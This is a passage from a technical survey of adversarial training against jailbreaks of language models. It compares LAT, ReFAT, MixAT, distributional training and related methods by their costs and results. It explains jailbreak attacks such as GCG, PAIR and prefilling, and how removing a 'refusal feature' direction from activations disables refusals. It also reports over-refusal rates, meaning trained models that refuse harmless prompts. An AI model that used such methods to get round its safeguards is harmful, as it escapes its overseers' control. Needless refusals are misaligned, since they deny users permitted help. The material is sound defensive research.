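where y is again the refusal. In the jailbreak experiments, the attack minimised the full refusal-training loss with the two answers swapped, so it made the refusal less likely as well as the harmful answer more likely. It changed only the activations of the prompt's tokens and left those of the answer alone.

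Sheshadri and colleagues chose hidden activations because deeper layers represent more abstract features. They hoped that training there would remove the mechanisms behind harmful answers, which ordinary fine-tuning seems mostly to suppress. Attacking several layers usually worked better than attacking one, so they settled on four roughly evenly spaced layers, which for jailbreaks were 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own limit ε. PGD optimises the four perturbations together, so one backward pass can supply the gradients for all of them. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* reports 11 forward and 11 backward passes per training example for LAT, which would fit ten attack steps and one update.

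An attack at layer 8 takes slightly less compute than an embedding attack, because its backward pass can stop there, skipping a quarter of the network. But the main jailbreak experiments combined LAT with CAT's embedding attack, so the backward pass still had to reach the input.

### Jailbreak results and cost

These are the attack success rates on Llama-3-8B, in per cent. A prefilling attack writes the first words of the model's answer for it, AutoPrompt is an older gradient search for tokens, and the many-shot attack puts many examples of compliance before the request:

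| Attack | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training + embedding attack + LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The combined method had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for the lowest, in every row. The model's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, a loss that refusal training alone did not cause. The true success rates are probably lower than those in the table, since Sheshadri and colleagues checked the automatic grader by hand and estimated that in some cases most of the attacks it marked as successful had failed.

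Refusal training alone produced much of the improvement, cutting GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 3.9%. This training included an away loss. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* tested refusal training without one on the same model, and GCG's success rate rose slightly, from 27.1% to 28.3%. The two experiments also used different data and graders, but the away loss may explain some of the improvement usually attributed to the attack used in training.

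The table doesn't separate the effect of LAT from that of the embedding attack, because the Llama-3 experiments had no run with the embedding attack alone. The Llama-2 experiments included one, and adding LAT made the model more robust on average for the same number of passes. The combined model refused 3.8% of harmless requests, compared with 2.4% for the original model. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried LAT without a target, which did about as well as targeted LAT against some attacks and much worse against others.

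On Llama-2, the combined method matched or beat R2D2, which trains on stored and updated jailbreak suffixes, on all but one measure. The combined method needed 9 times as many passes as refusal training, while R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many. That is a saving of about 730-fold in passes, but only about 36-fold in GPU hours. A forward pass takes less time in R2D2 than in LAT because GCG can test many candidate suffixes in one batch, and the pass count doesn't include the effect of this parallel processing.

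Even the 36-fold figure may not hold generally, because in Xhonneux and colleagues' timings of a single batch, R2D2 took 490 times as long as CAT. The two groups may have used different batch sizes and implementations. In absolute terms, LAT needs little compute. Every training run took under 12 hours, and R2D2 used eight GPUs, so R2D2 needed less than 96 GPU hours and LAT less than three.

### The refusal feature

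ReFAT (refusal feature adversarial training) computes one direction in the residual stream and removes it from the activations for every harmful prompt, so it doesn't have to search for a damaging perturbation for each one.

The direction is the refusal feature. At each layer l, take the activation h at the last token of the user's message, where the model is about to start its answer. The refusal feature is the average activation over a set of harmful prompts minus the average over a set of harmless ones:

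$$r^{(l)}=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmful}}}h^{(l)}(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmless}}}h^{(l)}(x)$$

Dividing r by its length gives a unit vector r̂. The product r̂ᵀh measures how far an activation extends along that direction, and subtracting that part removes it:

$$h'=h-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}h$$

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, with r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 10). Then r̂ᵀh is 11, the part to remove is 11r̂ = (6.6, 8.8), and h′ is (−1.6, 1.2). Because h′ is perpendicular to r̂, later layers get no information from that direction. The rest of the activation is unchanged.

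Researchers call this removal "ablation", and someone with access to the model's weights can use it as an attack. For this attack, *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* also adds back the average value that harmless prompts have along r̂. On Llama-3 this value isn't close to zero, and plain removal sometimes made the model's output worse.

### Training with the direction removed

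ReFAT fine-tunes the model to refuse harmful prompts. During training, it removes the refusal feature from a harmful prompt's activations with probability 0.5, in roughly the upper three quarters of the layers, so the model has to refuse without its main signal of harm. ReFAT also trains on harmless prompts with helpful answers, but leaves their activations unaltered. It doesn't alter any activations after training.

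Training changes the activations, which makes the refusal feature out of date, so ReFAT recomputes it every four updates from 32 randomly chosen harmful prompts and 32 harmless ones. Prompts of different lengths cause a problem for minibatch replay, but ReFAT can reuse the refusal feature between calculations because it is a single vector per layer that can be removed from any token of any prompt.

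The recalculation needs 64 forward passes and no backward passes. With batches of 32, four updates cover 128 examples, so the extra work comes to half a forward pass per example. The full count is 1.5 forward passes and 1 backward pass, compared with 11 of each for CAT and LAT, and 2,566 forward and 6 backward passes for R2D2. ReFAT therefore needs about 9 times fewer passes than CAT or LAT and about 1,030 times fewer than R2D2. (The published figure of 1,700 for R2D2 fits only if one counts forward passes alone.)

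The count of 1.5 forward passes per example seems too low for Gemma-7B, one of the three models in the experiments. Its batches held 8 examples, so four updates covered only 32, and the 64 extra passes added two per example. Each example therefore took 3 forward passes and 1 backward pass, which reduces the saving in computation over CAT from about 9-fold to 5.5-fold. Computing the direction less often, or from fewer prompts, would reduce the number of extra passes.

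Leaving out the harmless average during training saves a little time but may create a shortcut. If harmless prompts don't have a value near zero along r̂, a value of exactly zero is a sign that training has altered the activations, and the model could learn to refuse whenever that value appears. This shortcut can't fully explain ReFAT's results, though, because the ablation attack in the tests added the harmless average and still mostly failed.

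### Results on three models

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* used 5,000 harmful prompts, 5,000 ordinary ones and 150 harmless but risky-sounding ones from XSTest. The tests used 400 harmful requests, and the attack success rates are averages over three automatic judges. "Human" is a fixed set of jailbreak templates written by people:

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human | Ablation |
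|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 53.3 |
| | CAT | 11.8 | 16.1 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 36.5 |
| | LAT | 9.1 | 20.7 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 45.0 |
| | ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 |
| | CAT | 19.9 | 45.7 | 32.4 | 10.1 | 67.2 |
| | ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 |
| Gemma-7B | Original | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 92.8 |
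| | CAT | 14.9 | 14.8 | 9.1 | 9.4 | 64.4 |
| | ReFAT | 11.6 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 18.8 |

ReFAT and CAT defend about equally well against GCG, but ReFAT does better against PAIR on Mistral, where it brought the attack's success rate down to 21.8%, compared with 45.7% for CAT. If most of PAIR's rewrites work by hiding the same signal, training with that signal removed protects against them even when they lie far outside the region that an embedding attack searches.

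The ablation column is less impressive than it looks because ReFAT trains against ablation. The comparison also favours ReFAT in other ways. The researchers tuned ReFAT's removal probability and choice of layers on a small set of harmful requests, but ran CAT with its published settings. The LAT row comes from the model that Sheshadri and colleagues released, which was trained on different data.

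ReFAT had little effect on over-refusal. On 100 XSTest prompts held out from training, the refusal rate went from 2.8% to 2.4% on Llama-3, from 7.6% to 11.6% on Mistral and from 10.8% to 11.3% on Gemma. Refusal training on the same data without ablation also gave 11.6% on Mistral, so the rise there apparently came from training on refusals rather than from ablation. Answer quality barely changed either, with no model losing more than 0.7 points on MMLU.

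These rates may understate over-refusal. The model had trained on 150 prompts of the same kind, so the test doesn't show how it would handle unfamiliar borderline requests. The three judges are also safety classifiers, which can miss needless refusals, as LlamaGuard-3 did in Nguyen and colleagues' tests.

In preliminary experiments, training for more than one epoch tended to raise the average attack success rate, which the researchers attributed to overfitting. Extra epochs take little compute with ReFAT, but the compute it saves may be better used to train on new prompts.

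### Do jailbreaks really suppress one direction?

ReFAT relies on the idea that very different jailbreaks all weaken the refusal feature. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* supports this idea with three experiments.

The first is the comparison of activations before and after an attack. Every attack moved them away from the refusal feature, but the cosine similarity between this movement and the reverse of the refusal feature reached only about 0.5 on Llama-3 and Mistral in the published plots. At that value, the direction accounts for a quarter of the movement's squared length, and the other three quarters could reflect other effects.

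The second experiment is the most convincing. The researchers reran the successful jailbreaks while holding the refusal feature at its average value for undisguised harmful prompts, and nearly all of them stopped working. Holding the feature there lowered Llama-3's MT-Bench score only from 7.24 to 7.07 and its MMLU score from 65.9% to 65.5%, which suggests that the model was not simply refusing every request. The attacks therefore seem to succeed only if they suppress the refusal feature, at least in models without adversarial training.

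The third experiment tested whether the refusal feature is close to the worst possible perturbation. The researchers compared it with 99 random vectors of the same length, and in the last few layers it ranked near the top. This is a weak test, because a random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions has almost no effect on any particular behaviour. A comparison with PGD would have been much harder to pass.

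The main results also contain some evidence against the idea. LAT cut GCG's success rate on Llama-3 from 27.1% to 9.1%, but ablation still succeeded 45.0% of the time. A model can evidently resist GCG even when its refusals depend heavily on one direction. Several of the GCG attacks that beat ReFAT pushed the model into answering in Italian or in slang, while the prompts used to compute the refusal feature were mostly standard English. The researchers suggest computing the feature from more varied prompts.

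Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, looked at what adversarial training does to the direction itself. They compared three versions of Llama-2-7B: the original chat model, one trained with attacks on the embeddings, and one trained with LAT at the fourth layer. For 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, they computed the difference in activations and used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which these differences varied most:

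| Model | First direction | Second direction | Refusals after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Embedding attacks | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

The first two columns give each direction's share of the variance. The last column gives the share of 520 harmful requests that the model still refused after the researchers removed its own refusal direction.

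After LAT, the top two directions explained about three quarters of the variance, more than in the original model. Abbas and colleagues, who had expected LAT to spread refusal over many directions, describe this as a more concentrated representation. But most of the increase came from the second direction, whose share quadrupled, while the first direction's share grew by only about five percentage points. Refusal therefore looks more two-dimensional in the LAT model than in the original.

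This complicates ReFAT's assumption without refuting it. Removing a single direction still disabled most refusals in all three models, and the LAT model's direction was the most effective attack on all three. But the direction changes with training. The LAT model resisted the original model's direction better than its own, so a direction computed once at the start could soon become a weak attack, which is a good reason to recalculate it regularly, as ReFAT does. If a second direction grows during training, removing only one might also leave the model a signal it can still use. A version of ReFAT that removed the top two or three directions would need no extra passes, since they can all be computed from the same activations.

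The evidence is limited to one model, and the LAT tested was the older, untargeted kind, applied at a single layer. After ablation, the difference between the LAT model (16.9%) and the original (20.4%) is within the margin of error. The advantage of embedding attacks is better supported, because CAT also resisted ablation better than LAT on Llama-3. Abbas and colleagues did not test text jailbreaks, so their results show how refusal is stored but not how ordinary attacks defeat it.

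### A pruned copy for the attack

ReFAT depends on knowing in advance which direction matters. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the PGD search but uses less computation for each step. Its experiments use language models converted into classifiers that assign one of two labels to a text. These models don't chat or refuse requests, so the experiments provide no evidence about over-refusal and no direct evidence about jailbreaks.

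The method has two parts. The first reduces the cost of the update by freezing the whole model and training one small module at a single layer. This technique is representation fine-tuning, or ReFT (no relation to ReFAT). The module changes an activation h to

$$\Phi(h)=h+R^{\top}(Wh+b-Rh)$$

The matrix R picks out 64 directions in the activation. The module replaces the activation's values along those directions with Wh + b and leaves the remaining thousands of directions unchanged. Training changes only R, W and b, which make up 0.0118% of the parameters on average.

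A module this small needs careful placement. When it acted only on the last token, an attack on nearby tokens leaked through the attention mechanism, and GCG succeeded 61% of the time on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. Covering the last 20 tokens reduced this to 26%. On Llama-3.1-8B, increasing the number of directions from 4 to 64 lowered GCG's success rate from 94% to 15%.

The second part is a smaller copy of the model, used to compute the attack. Each transformer layer contains an MLP block, which is a pair of large matrices with thousands of neurons between them. These blocks hold about two thirds of the model's parameters. He and colleagues removed a quarter of the MLP neurons from the copy. They ran eight PGD steps on the copy's hidden activations, transferred the resulting δ to the full model, and updated the module there.

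To decide which neurons to keep, they gave each neuron j a score over a small set of unaltered training texts:

$$s_j=\sum_{x}\sum_{t}\left|\,a_{t,j}(x)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{t,j}}\right|$$

Here a is the neuron's activation at token t. Switching the neuron off would change its activation by −a, so the product estimates the resulting change in loss. A neuron scores highly only if it is active and the loss is sensitive to it. Across all layers, the copy keeps the top 75% of neurons, which are mainly in the early and middle layers.

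The results depend strongly on which neurons are removed from the attack model. On a film-review task with Pythia, GCG succeeded 26% of the time after training with the unpruned model as the attacker. Removing a quarter of the neurons by score raised this rate to 33%, while removing a random quarter raised it to 95%. Keeping the neurons whose average activation differed most between the two labels did no better than random removal, at 97%. That rule resembles the difference in averages used to compute the refusal feature, and its poor result suggests that a feature can distinguish two kinds of input without being the one an attack needs. Removing half the neurons by score raised GCG's success rate to 89%.

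### Savings and lost robustness

The next table compares the method with LAT, in a version that updates every parameter. IMDB is the film-review task, EnronSpam asks whether an email is spam, and PasswordMatch is an artificial task with very short inputs. Both attacks add ten tokens to the text, which GCG chooses by gradient and RandomToken by chance. The rates are in per cent, each from up to 100 examples:

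| Task and model | GCG: LAT / pruned copy | RandomToken: LAT / pruned copy | Computation saved per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, Llama-3.1-8B | 2 / 15 | 0 / 5 | 16% |
| IMDB, Qwen-2.5-3B | 10 / 26 | 6 / 38 | 41% |
| IMDB, Pythia-1.4B | 14 / 33 | 1 / 14 | 31% |
| EnronSpam, Pythia-1.4B | 29 / 8 | 11 / 2 | – |
| PasswordMatch, Pythia-1.4B | 88 / 52 | 51 / 52 | – |

The average saving is 29.6%. On IMDB, pruning clearly reduced robustness on all three models. On EnronSpam, the pruned method was more robust than LAT, and He and colleagues suggest that pruning may have removed irrelevant neurons and left a cleaner attack. On PasswordMatch it did better than LAT against GCG, but neither method gave much protection, while R2D2 limited GCG's success rate to 4%. Ten added tokens nearly double the length of some PasswordMatch inputs, a far bigger change than the attacks in training prepare a model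 for.

The reported 16% saving for Llama may be too low. The published formula gives almost exactly the reported amount of computation if no neurons were removed from the copy. With a quarter removed, the saving should be about 28%. Part of the 41% saving for Qwen comes from shorter backward passes, because the method attacked layer 18 and LAT attacked layer 8. LAT could have had the same shorter passes by attacking the same layer.

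Measured times fell by 31.8% on Pythia but only 12.7% on Qwen, where fixed overheads took up more of each step. The memory savings matter more. Peak memory use fell by 57% on Pythia and 74% on Qwen, which could determine whether a model fits on one GPU.

A 30% saving in computation is small compared with ReFAT's nine-fold reduction. It would matter more if ReFAT's single direction missed important attacks, because a pruned copy can still search for the most damaging perturbation. He and colleagues expect the savings to carry over to models that generate text, but leave the question of robustness open. Pruning might also be combined with minibatch replay. The pruned copy contains the same trainable module as the full model, so its backward passes could also update that module, though the gradients would be approximate.

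## MixAT and distributional training: what cheap attacks miss

Replay, ReFAT and pruned copies reduce the computation needed to attack a given harmful prompt, but none of them adds new prompts, so the model still trains on a fixed list of requests. CAT covers only a small region around each request, and rewritten prompts like PAIR's may fall outside it. Four later methods try to address this gap by adding prompts, changing how much each prompt counts, or changing what the model learns from it.

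### MixAT: embedding attacks on paraphrased prompts

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, moved the starting point of CAT's attack. In about half of the training batches, another language model first paraphrases the harmful requests, using persuasion strategies drawn at random from a list of 40. PGD then takes ten steps from the embeddings of the paraphrase. In the other batches it starts from the plain request, as in CAT. If R(x) is the set of paraphrases of x, the attack on a paraphrased batch searches

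$$N(x)=\big\{x'+\delta\;:\;x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\big\}$$

The mixing parameter α is the probability that a batch uses paraphrases, and is normally 0.5. MixAT uses the same number of attack steps as CAT, so the extra compute goes into prompts.

To test the models, Dékány and colleagues used seven attacks: the plain request, jailbreaks written by people, GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP (which explores a branching tree of rewrites) and the persuasive paraphrases themselves. They count a request as broken if at least one attack succeeds:

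$$\mathrm{ALO}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{a}\,c_{i,a}$$

Here c is 1 if attack a gets a harmful answer to request i, and 0 otherwise. If two attacks each break 30% of the requests, the combined rate can be anywhere from 30% to 60%, depending on how many requests both attacks break. The combined rate is closer to what a real attacker can achieve than any single attack's rate. But adding an attack can raise the combined rate and never lower it, so the rate isn't comparable between studies that use different attacks.

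The next table gives results on 40 HarmBench requests. The over-refusal column is the share of 250 harmless XSTest prompts that the model did not answer. All figures are percentages except MT-Bench, which is out of 100 here:

| Model | Training | PAIR | GCG | At least one attack | Over-refusal | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100 | 1.2 | 61.4 |
| | R2D2 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 66.4 | 50.2 |
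| | CAT | 55.0 | 12.5 | 67.5 | 50.0 | 53.7 |
| | LAT | 85.0 | 45.0 | 97.5 | 6.8 | 62.1 |
| | MixAT | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 26.0 | 54.3 |
| | MixAT + GCG | 5.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 43.6 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 67.5 | 47.5 | 90.0 | 2.0 | 73.3 |
| | CAT | 70.0 | 7.5 | 82.5 | 51.6 | 65.7 |
| | LAT (released model) | 20.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 36.4 | 67.3 |
| | MixAT | 2.5 | 22.5 | 25.0 | 60.0 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Original | 82.5 | 70.0 | 100 | 0.8 | 85.3 |
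| | CAT | 72.5 | 5.0 | 92.5 | 47.6 | 71.8 |
| | LAT | 42.5 | 27.5 | 75.0 | 21.2 | 82.6 |
| | MixAT | 7.5 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 59.6 | 62.3 |

CAT and R2D2 are both weak against attacks that reword requests. Against CAT on Qwen, GCG succeeded 5% of the time and PAIR 72.5%. R2D2 stopped GCG completely on Zephyr, but persuasive paraphrases succeeded on 65% of requests. MixAT did well against PAIR and TAP without training on either, but both use a language model to rewrite requests, so they resemble the paraphrases it trained on. GCG doesn't rewrite requests this way, and on Llama-3 it succeeded more often against MixAT than against CAT.

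MixAT's robustness depends more on how it combines paraphrases with embedding attacks than on either one alone. Training Zephyr on unperturbed paraphrases alone left 77.5% of requests open to at least one attack. Alternating between unperturbed paraphrases and embedding attacks on plain requests reduced this to 22.5%, still above MixAT's 15.0%.

Some of these rates are noisy. When Dékány and colleagues generated the attacks three times against one CAT model, the combined rate was 70%, 40% and 55%. For MixAT it was 12.5%, 17.5% and 15%. The gap between the methods still appeared on 240 requests, with GCG and the human jailbreaks left out, where the combined rate was 56.2% for CAT and 6.7% for MixAT.

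### MixAT's effect on ordinary answers

MMLU fell by at most 2.1 points on these three models, but MT-Bench fell by 17.7 points on Llama-3 and 23 on Qwen. On Llama-3, the released LAT model gave better answers than MixAT and refused fewer harmless prompts, while MixAT was more robust, so neither is better overall. (Dékány and colleagues could not reproduce that LAT model's robustness with the public code.)

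Over-refusal also varied a lot between training runs. Three MixAT runs on Zephyr differed only in the random seed. All three had a combined attack success rate of 12.5%, but they refused 11.6%, 26.0% and 37.2% of the XSTest prompts. A developer could therefore train several models and keep the one that refuses least, which is practical when a run takes a few hours.

Runs with different values of α hint at one cause of over-refusal. With α = 0, where every batch uses plain requests, Zephyr refused 54.4% of the XSTest prompts. With α = 1, where every batch uses perturbed paraphrases, it refused 6.4%, and its combined attack success rate was 12.5%. XSTest prompts are short and direct, like plain harmful requests, so perhaps a model that never trains on plain requests is less likely to refuse XSTest prompts. But the refusal rates for values in between follow no clear trend (13.6% at α = 0.8 and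 46.4% at 0.9), and variation between seeds could explain much of this. The model with α = 1 also answered 7.5% of the plain harmful requests.

Dékány and colleagues also adjusted trained MixAT models without further training by multiplying their LoRA matrices by a constant. Values between 0.5 and 1 kept Zephyr fairly robust with little loss of utility, while values above 1 increased over-refusal.

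### Training times

Dékány and colleagues estimated these costs for Zephyr-7B, taking the R2D2 figures from Mazeika and colleagues:

| Training | GPUs | Time | Model updates | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 8 × A100 | 16 h | 2,000 | $192.0 |
| CAT | 2 × A100 | 6 h 40 min | 760 | $20.0 |
| LAT | 1 × H200 | 1 h 40 min | 100 | $8.3 |
| Paraphrases only | 2 × A100 | 2 h 50 min | 300 | $8.9 |
| MixAT | 2 × A100 | 4 h | 300 | $11.2 |
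| MixAT | 1 × H200 | 2 h 5 min | 300 | $10.6 |
| MixAT + GCG | 1 × H200 | 16 h | 300 | $80.2 |

MixAT finished before CAT only because it trained for two epochs instead of five. Each MixAT update took about 48 seconds, compared with 32 for CAT on the same GPUs. The shorter schedule doesn't explain MixAT's robustness, because CAT was slightly less robust with two epochs than with five. CAT's combined attack success rate was 75.0% with two epochs, and three more epochs lowered it by 7.5 points. Adding paraphrases lowered the rate by 60 points and made each update take about 50% longer.

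Adding GCG made training take almost eight times as long because of the extra attack steps, even though only one training prompt in ten received a GCG suffix, optimised for 100 steps. The combined attack success rate on Zephyr fell from 15.0% (six of 40 requests) to 7.5% (three of 40).

Generating all the attacks in advance, against the model before adversarial training, saved time but raised the combined rate from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama-3. Those attacks were much more out of date than the ones minibatch replay would use, but the result still supports recomputing the perturbation as the model changes.

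### Distributional adversarial training: sampling new prompts

Adversarial training can fail because its search misses the worst perturbation of a prompt, or because its training prompts leave out whole regions of language. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that research has concentrated on the first problem and neglected the second. They give the examples of requests put into the past tense or translated into another language, which can get past models that resist heavily optimised attacks.

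Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), fills the list with a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it produces an answer to a given prompt. A diffusion model can fill in missing text anywhere, so it can also start from a given answer and produce prompts likely to lead to it. Hu and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, ran them on the model they wanted to train, and kept the 16 per behaviour that drew the most harmful answers. Training then applies CAT's embedding attack to those prompts:

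$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{y,\;x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}L_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta)\Big]+\lambda\,L_{\text{KL}}$$

Here y is a harmful answer, p_diff is the diffusion model's distribution over prompts, and L_adv combines CAT's toward and away losses. L_KL penalises the model for drifting from its original answers to ordinary prompts. Hu and colleagues dropped CAT's cut-offs and its limit on the size of δ in both DAT and the CAT model they compared it with, so only the number of steps restricts the attack.

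Most of the extra compute goes into generating prompts, and the amount may be large. Hu and colleagues don't report sampling time or GPU hours, but *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) used the same diffusion model to generate prompts in 64 steps each. At that rate, 100,000 candidates need 6.4 million forward passes. If each of the six epochs covers all 1,600 selected prompts, training on them with 20 attack steps takes about 420,000 forward and backward passes, 15 times fewer. Sampling needs no gradients and runs well in large batches, so the difference in time should be smaller than the difference in passes. The candidates can also be reused for other models, with only the filtering repeated.

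Hu and colleagues tested the models on 100 requests from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. "Best-of-N" tries many random misspellings and rearrangements of a request, and "sampled prompts" come from the diffusion model. The figures are percentages:

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Sampled prompts | Any attack | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 34.0 | 63.8 |
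| | CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 53.6 | 63.7 |
| | LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 55.6 | 61.9 |
| | MixAT + GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 54.4 | 61.2 |
| | Sampling only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 46.4 | 64.4 |
| | DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 53.6 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Original | 92 | 45 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 25.2 | 78.9 |
| | CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 92 | 93 | 45.6 | 78.7 |
| | MixAT + GCG | 5 | 2 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 61.2 | 77.8 |
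| | DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 18 | 53.6 | 77.3 |

Sampled prompts broke every earlier method, including MixAT with GCG, at least 75% of the time. DAT reduced the success rate to 32% and 14%. Both parts of DAT are necessary. Without the embedding attack, the model resisted sampled prompts but failed against Best-of-N.

The harmful requests in the test were new to the model, but the attack sampled its prompts from the same diffusion model that produced DAT's training data. On Llama-3, most of DAT's advantage over CAT comes from this attack. DAT did slightly better than CAT against PAIR and slightly worse against GCG. On Qwen, DAT also beat CAT against GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N, which is better evidence that the new prompts help in general. Hu and colleagues didn't test past-tense or translated requests, so we don't know whether DAT closes the gaps that motivated it.

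The quality of the prompts matters more than their number. After Llama-3 was trained on one well-chosen prompt per behaviour, sampled prompts still succeeded 54% of the time. Training on 16 well-chosen prompts cut this to 22%, but with the 16 least effective prompts of the 1,000, the rate was 61%. Over-refusal stayed at around 60% as the number of good prompts rose, so in this experiment, training on more varied harmful prompts didn't increase it.

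Hu and colleagues also proved that DAT's expected loss is within 2Mε of the loss over all real harmful prompts, where M is the largest possible loss and ε here measures how much the sampler's prompts differ from real ones. The bound offers no practical guarantee, because nobody has measured ε and because keeping only the 16 most effective prompts changes the distribution that the proof assumes.

The over-refusal rates in this table are not comparable with MixAT's. The original Llama-3 refused 2.0% of the XSTest prompts in Dékány and colleagues' test and 34.0% in Hu and colleagues', presumably because the two groups counted refusals differently.

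### WARDEN: more weight on hard examples

WARDEN leaves the prompts and the attack alone. CAT, CAPO and MixAT minimise the average loss over the harmful prompts in a batch, so a few prompts that still defeat the model may have little influence. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, instead minimise the average under the worst set of weights that stays close to equal weighting. For a batch of B prompts with adversarial losses Lᵢ, the objective is

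$$\min_{\theta}\,\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \lambda r+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\Big(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big)$$

The radius r limits how unequal the weights can become, and κ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. λ controls how sharply the weights favour high losses. Suppose a batch has two prompts with losses of 1 and 3. If λ + κ is 10, the higher-loss prompt gets 55% of the weight, and if λ + κ is 2, it gets 73%. WARDEN either learns λ along with the model or recomputes it for every batch. The reweighting uses losses that have already been computed, so it needs no further passes through the network.

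These results compare each method with and without WARDEN. Attack success is the average over plain requests, human jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG on 40 requests. The last column counts refusals on the 40 plainly harmless prompts from the CAT experiments:

| Model and method | λ | Attack success, % (without / with) | Refused (without / with) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | recomputed | 22.6 / 12.1 | 1 / 21 |
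| Mistral-7B, CAPO | recomputed | 44.1 / 20.6 | 1 / 2 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | recomputed | 10.0 / 5.8 | 0 / 2 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | learned | 6.3 / 0.0 | 0 / 14 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | recomputed | 6.3 / 4.5 | 0 / 0 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | learned | 3.1 / 1.3 | 4 / 0 |

On Mistral, reweighting halved CAPO's attack success rate with almost no new refusals. On Zephyr, it reduced attack success nearly as much, but the model then refused more than half of the harmless prompts. Zephyr's MMLU score fell by less than two points, so it gave little indication of this over-refusal. Extra weight on the hardest harmful prompts may have had this effect because CAPO has no utility data to counteract a shift towards refusal. But Llama-3 also started refusing when trained using CAT with a learned λ, even though CAT does have utility data.

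The strength of the reweighting needs tuning. On Mistral, holding λ fixed at 5 gave an average attack success rate of 53.6%, worse than CAPO without reweighting. A radius above about 0.1 also made CAPO less robust, perhaps because a few prompts dominated the updates.

The tests didn't include PAIR, TAP or persuasive paraphrases, the attacks that CAT handles worst. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues acknowledge that emphasising hard examples doesn't guarantee robustness to attacks very different from those in training. If no prompt in the list resembles a given rewrite, reweighting the prompts can't add one.

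### Adversarial Self-Distillation: recovering from an unsafe opening

Akhondzadeh and colleagues question what a model learns when every harmful prompt has the same refusal. Training on "Sorry, I can't do that" teaches the model which words to produce at each point in that sentence, but doesn't directly teach it what to do if an answer has already begun to comply. They prove that if a model could set its behaviour at each point independently, two models could have the same training loss even though one always recovers after beginning to comply and the other never does. Real networks share parameters between these situations, so only an experiment can show how they behave.

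The experiment used 59 harmful answers that the original Qwen2.5-14B had given to 30 requests. Akhondzadeh and colleagues gave each trained model a request and up to the first 16 tokens of a harmful answer, then sampled eight continuations. The DAT model almost always refused when given only the request. When also given eight tokens of the answer, it no longer refused explicitly, but it complied in only a minority of cases. Mostly it stopped early or repeated meaningless text. This failure to recover was usually not harmful, so counting only harmful answers would miss it.

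Of the DAT-trained Qwen model's 100,000 answers to plain harmful requests, 99.66% were the same sentence. DAT also made differently worded refusals much less probable than they were in the original model.

Their alternative, Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD), trains the model on its own unsafe answers. The model receives a disguised request x̃ and writes an answer y. A frozen copy receives the plain request x, which it would normally refuse, and computes how it would continue from each point in the same answer. The loss averages the difference over the answer's R tokens:

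$$L=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{t=1}^{R}D_{\text{KL}}\Big(f_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde x,y_{<t})\,\Big\|\,f_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

The divergence D_KL is large when the model gives high probability to a next token that has low probability under the copy. Only answers judged harmful count towards this loss. A second loss of the same kind, on ordinary prompts, keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour.

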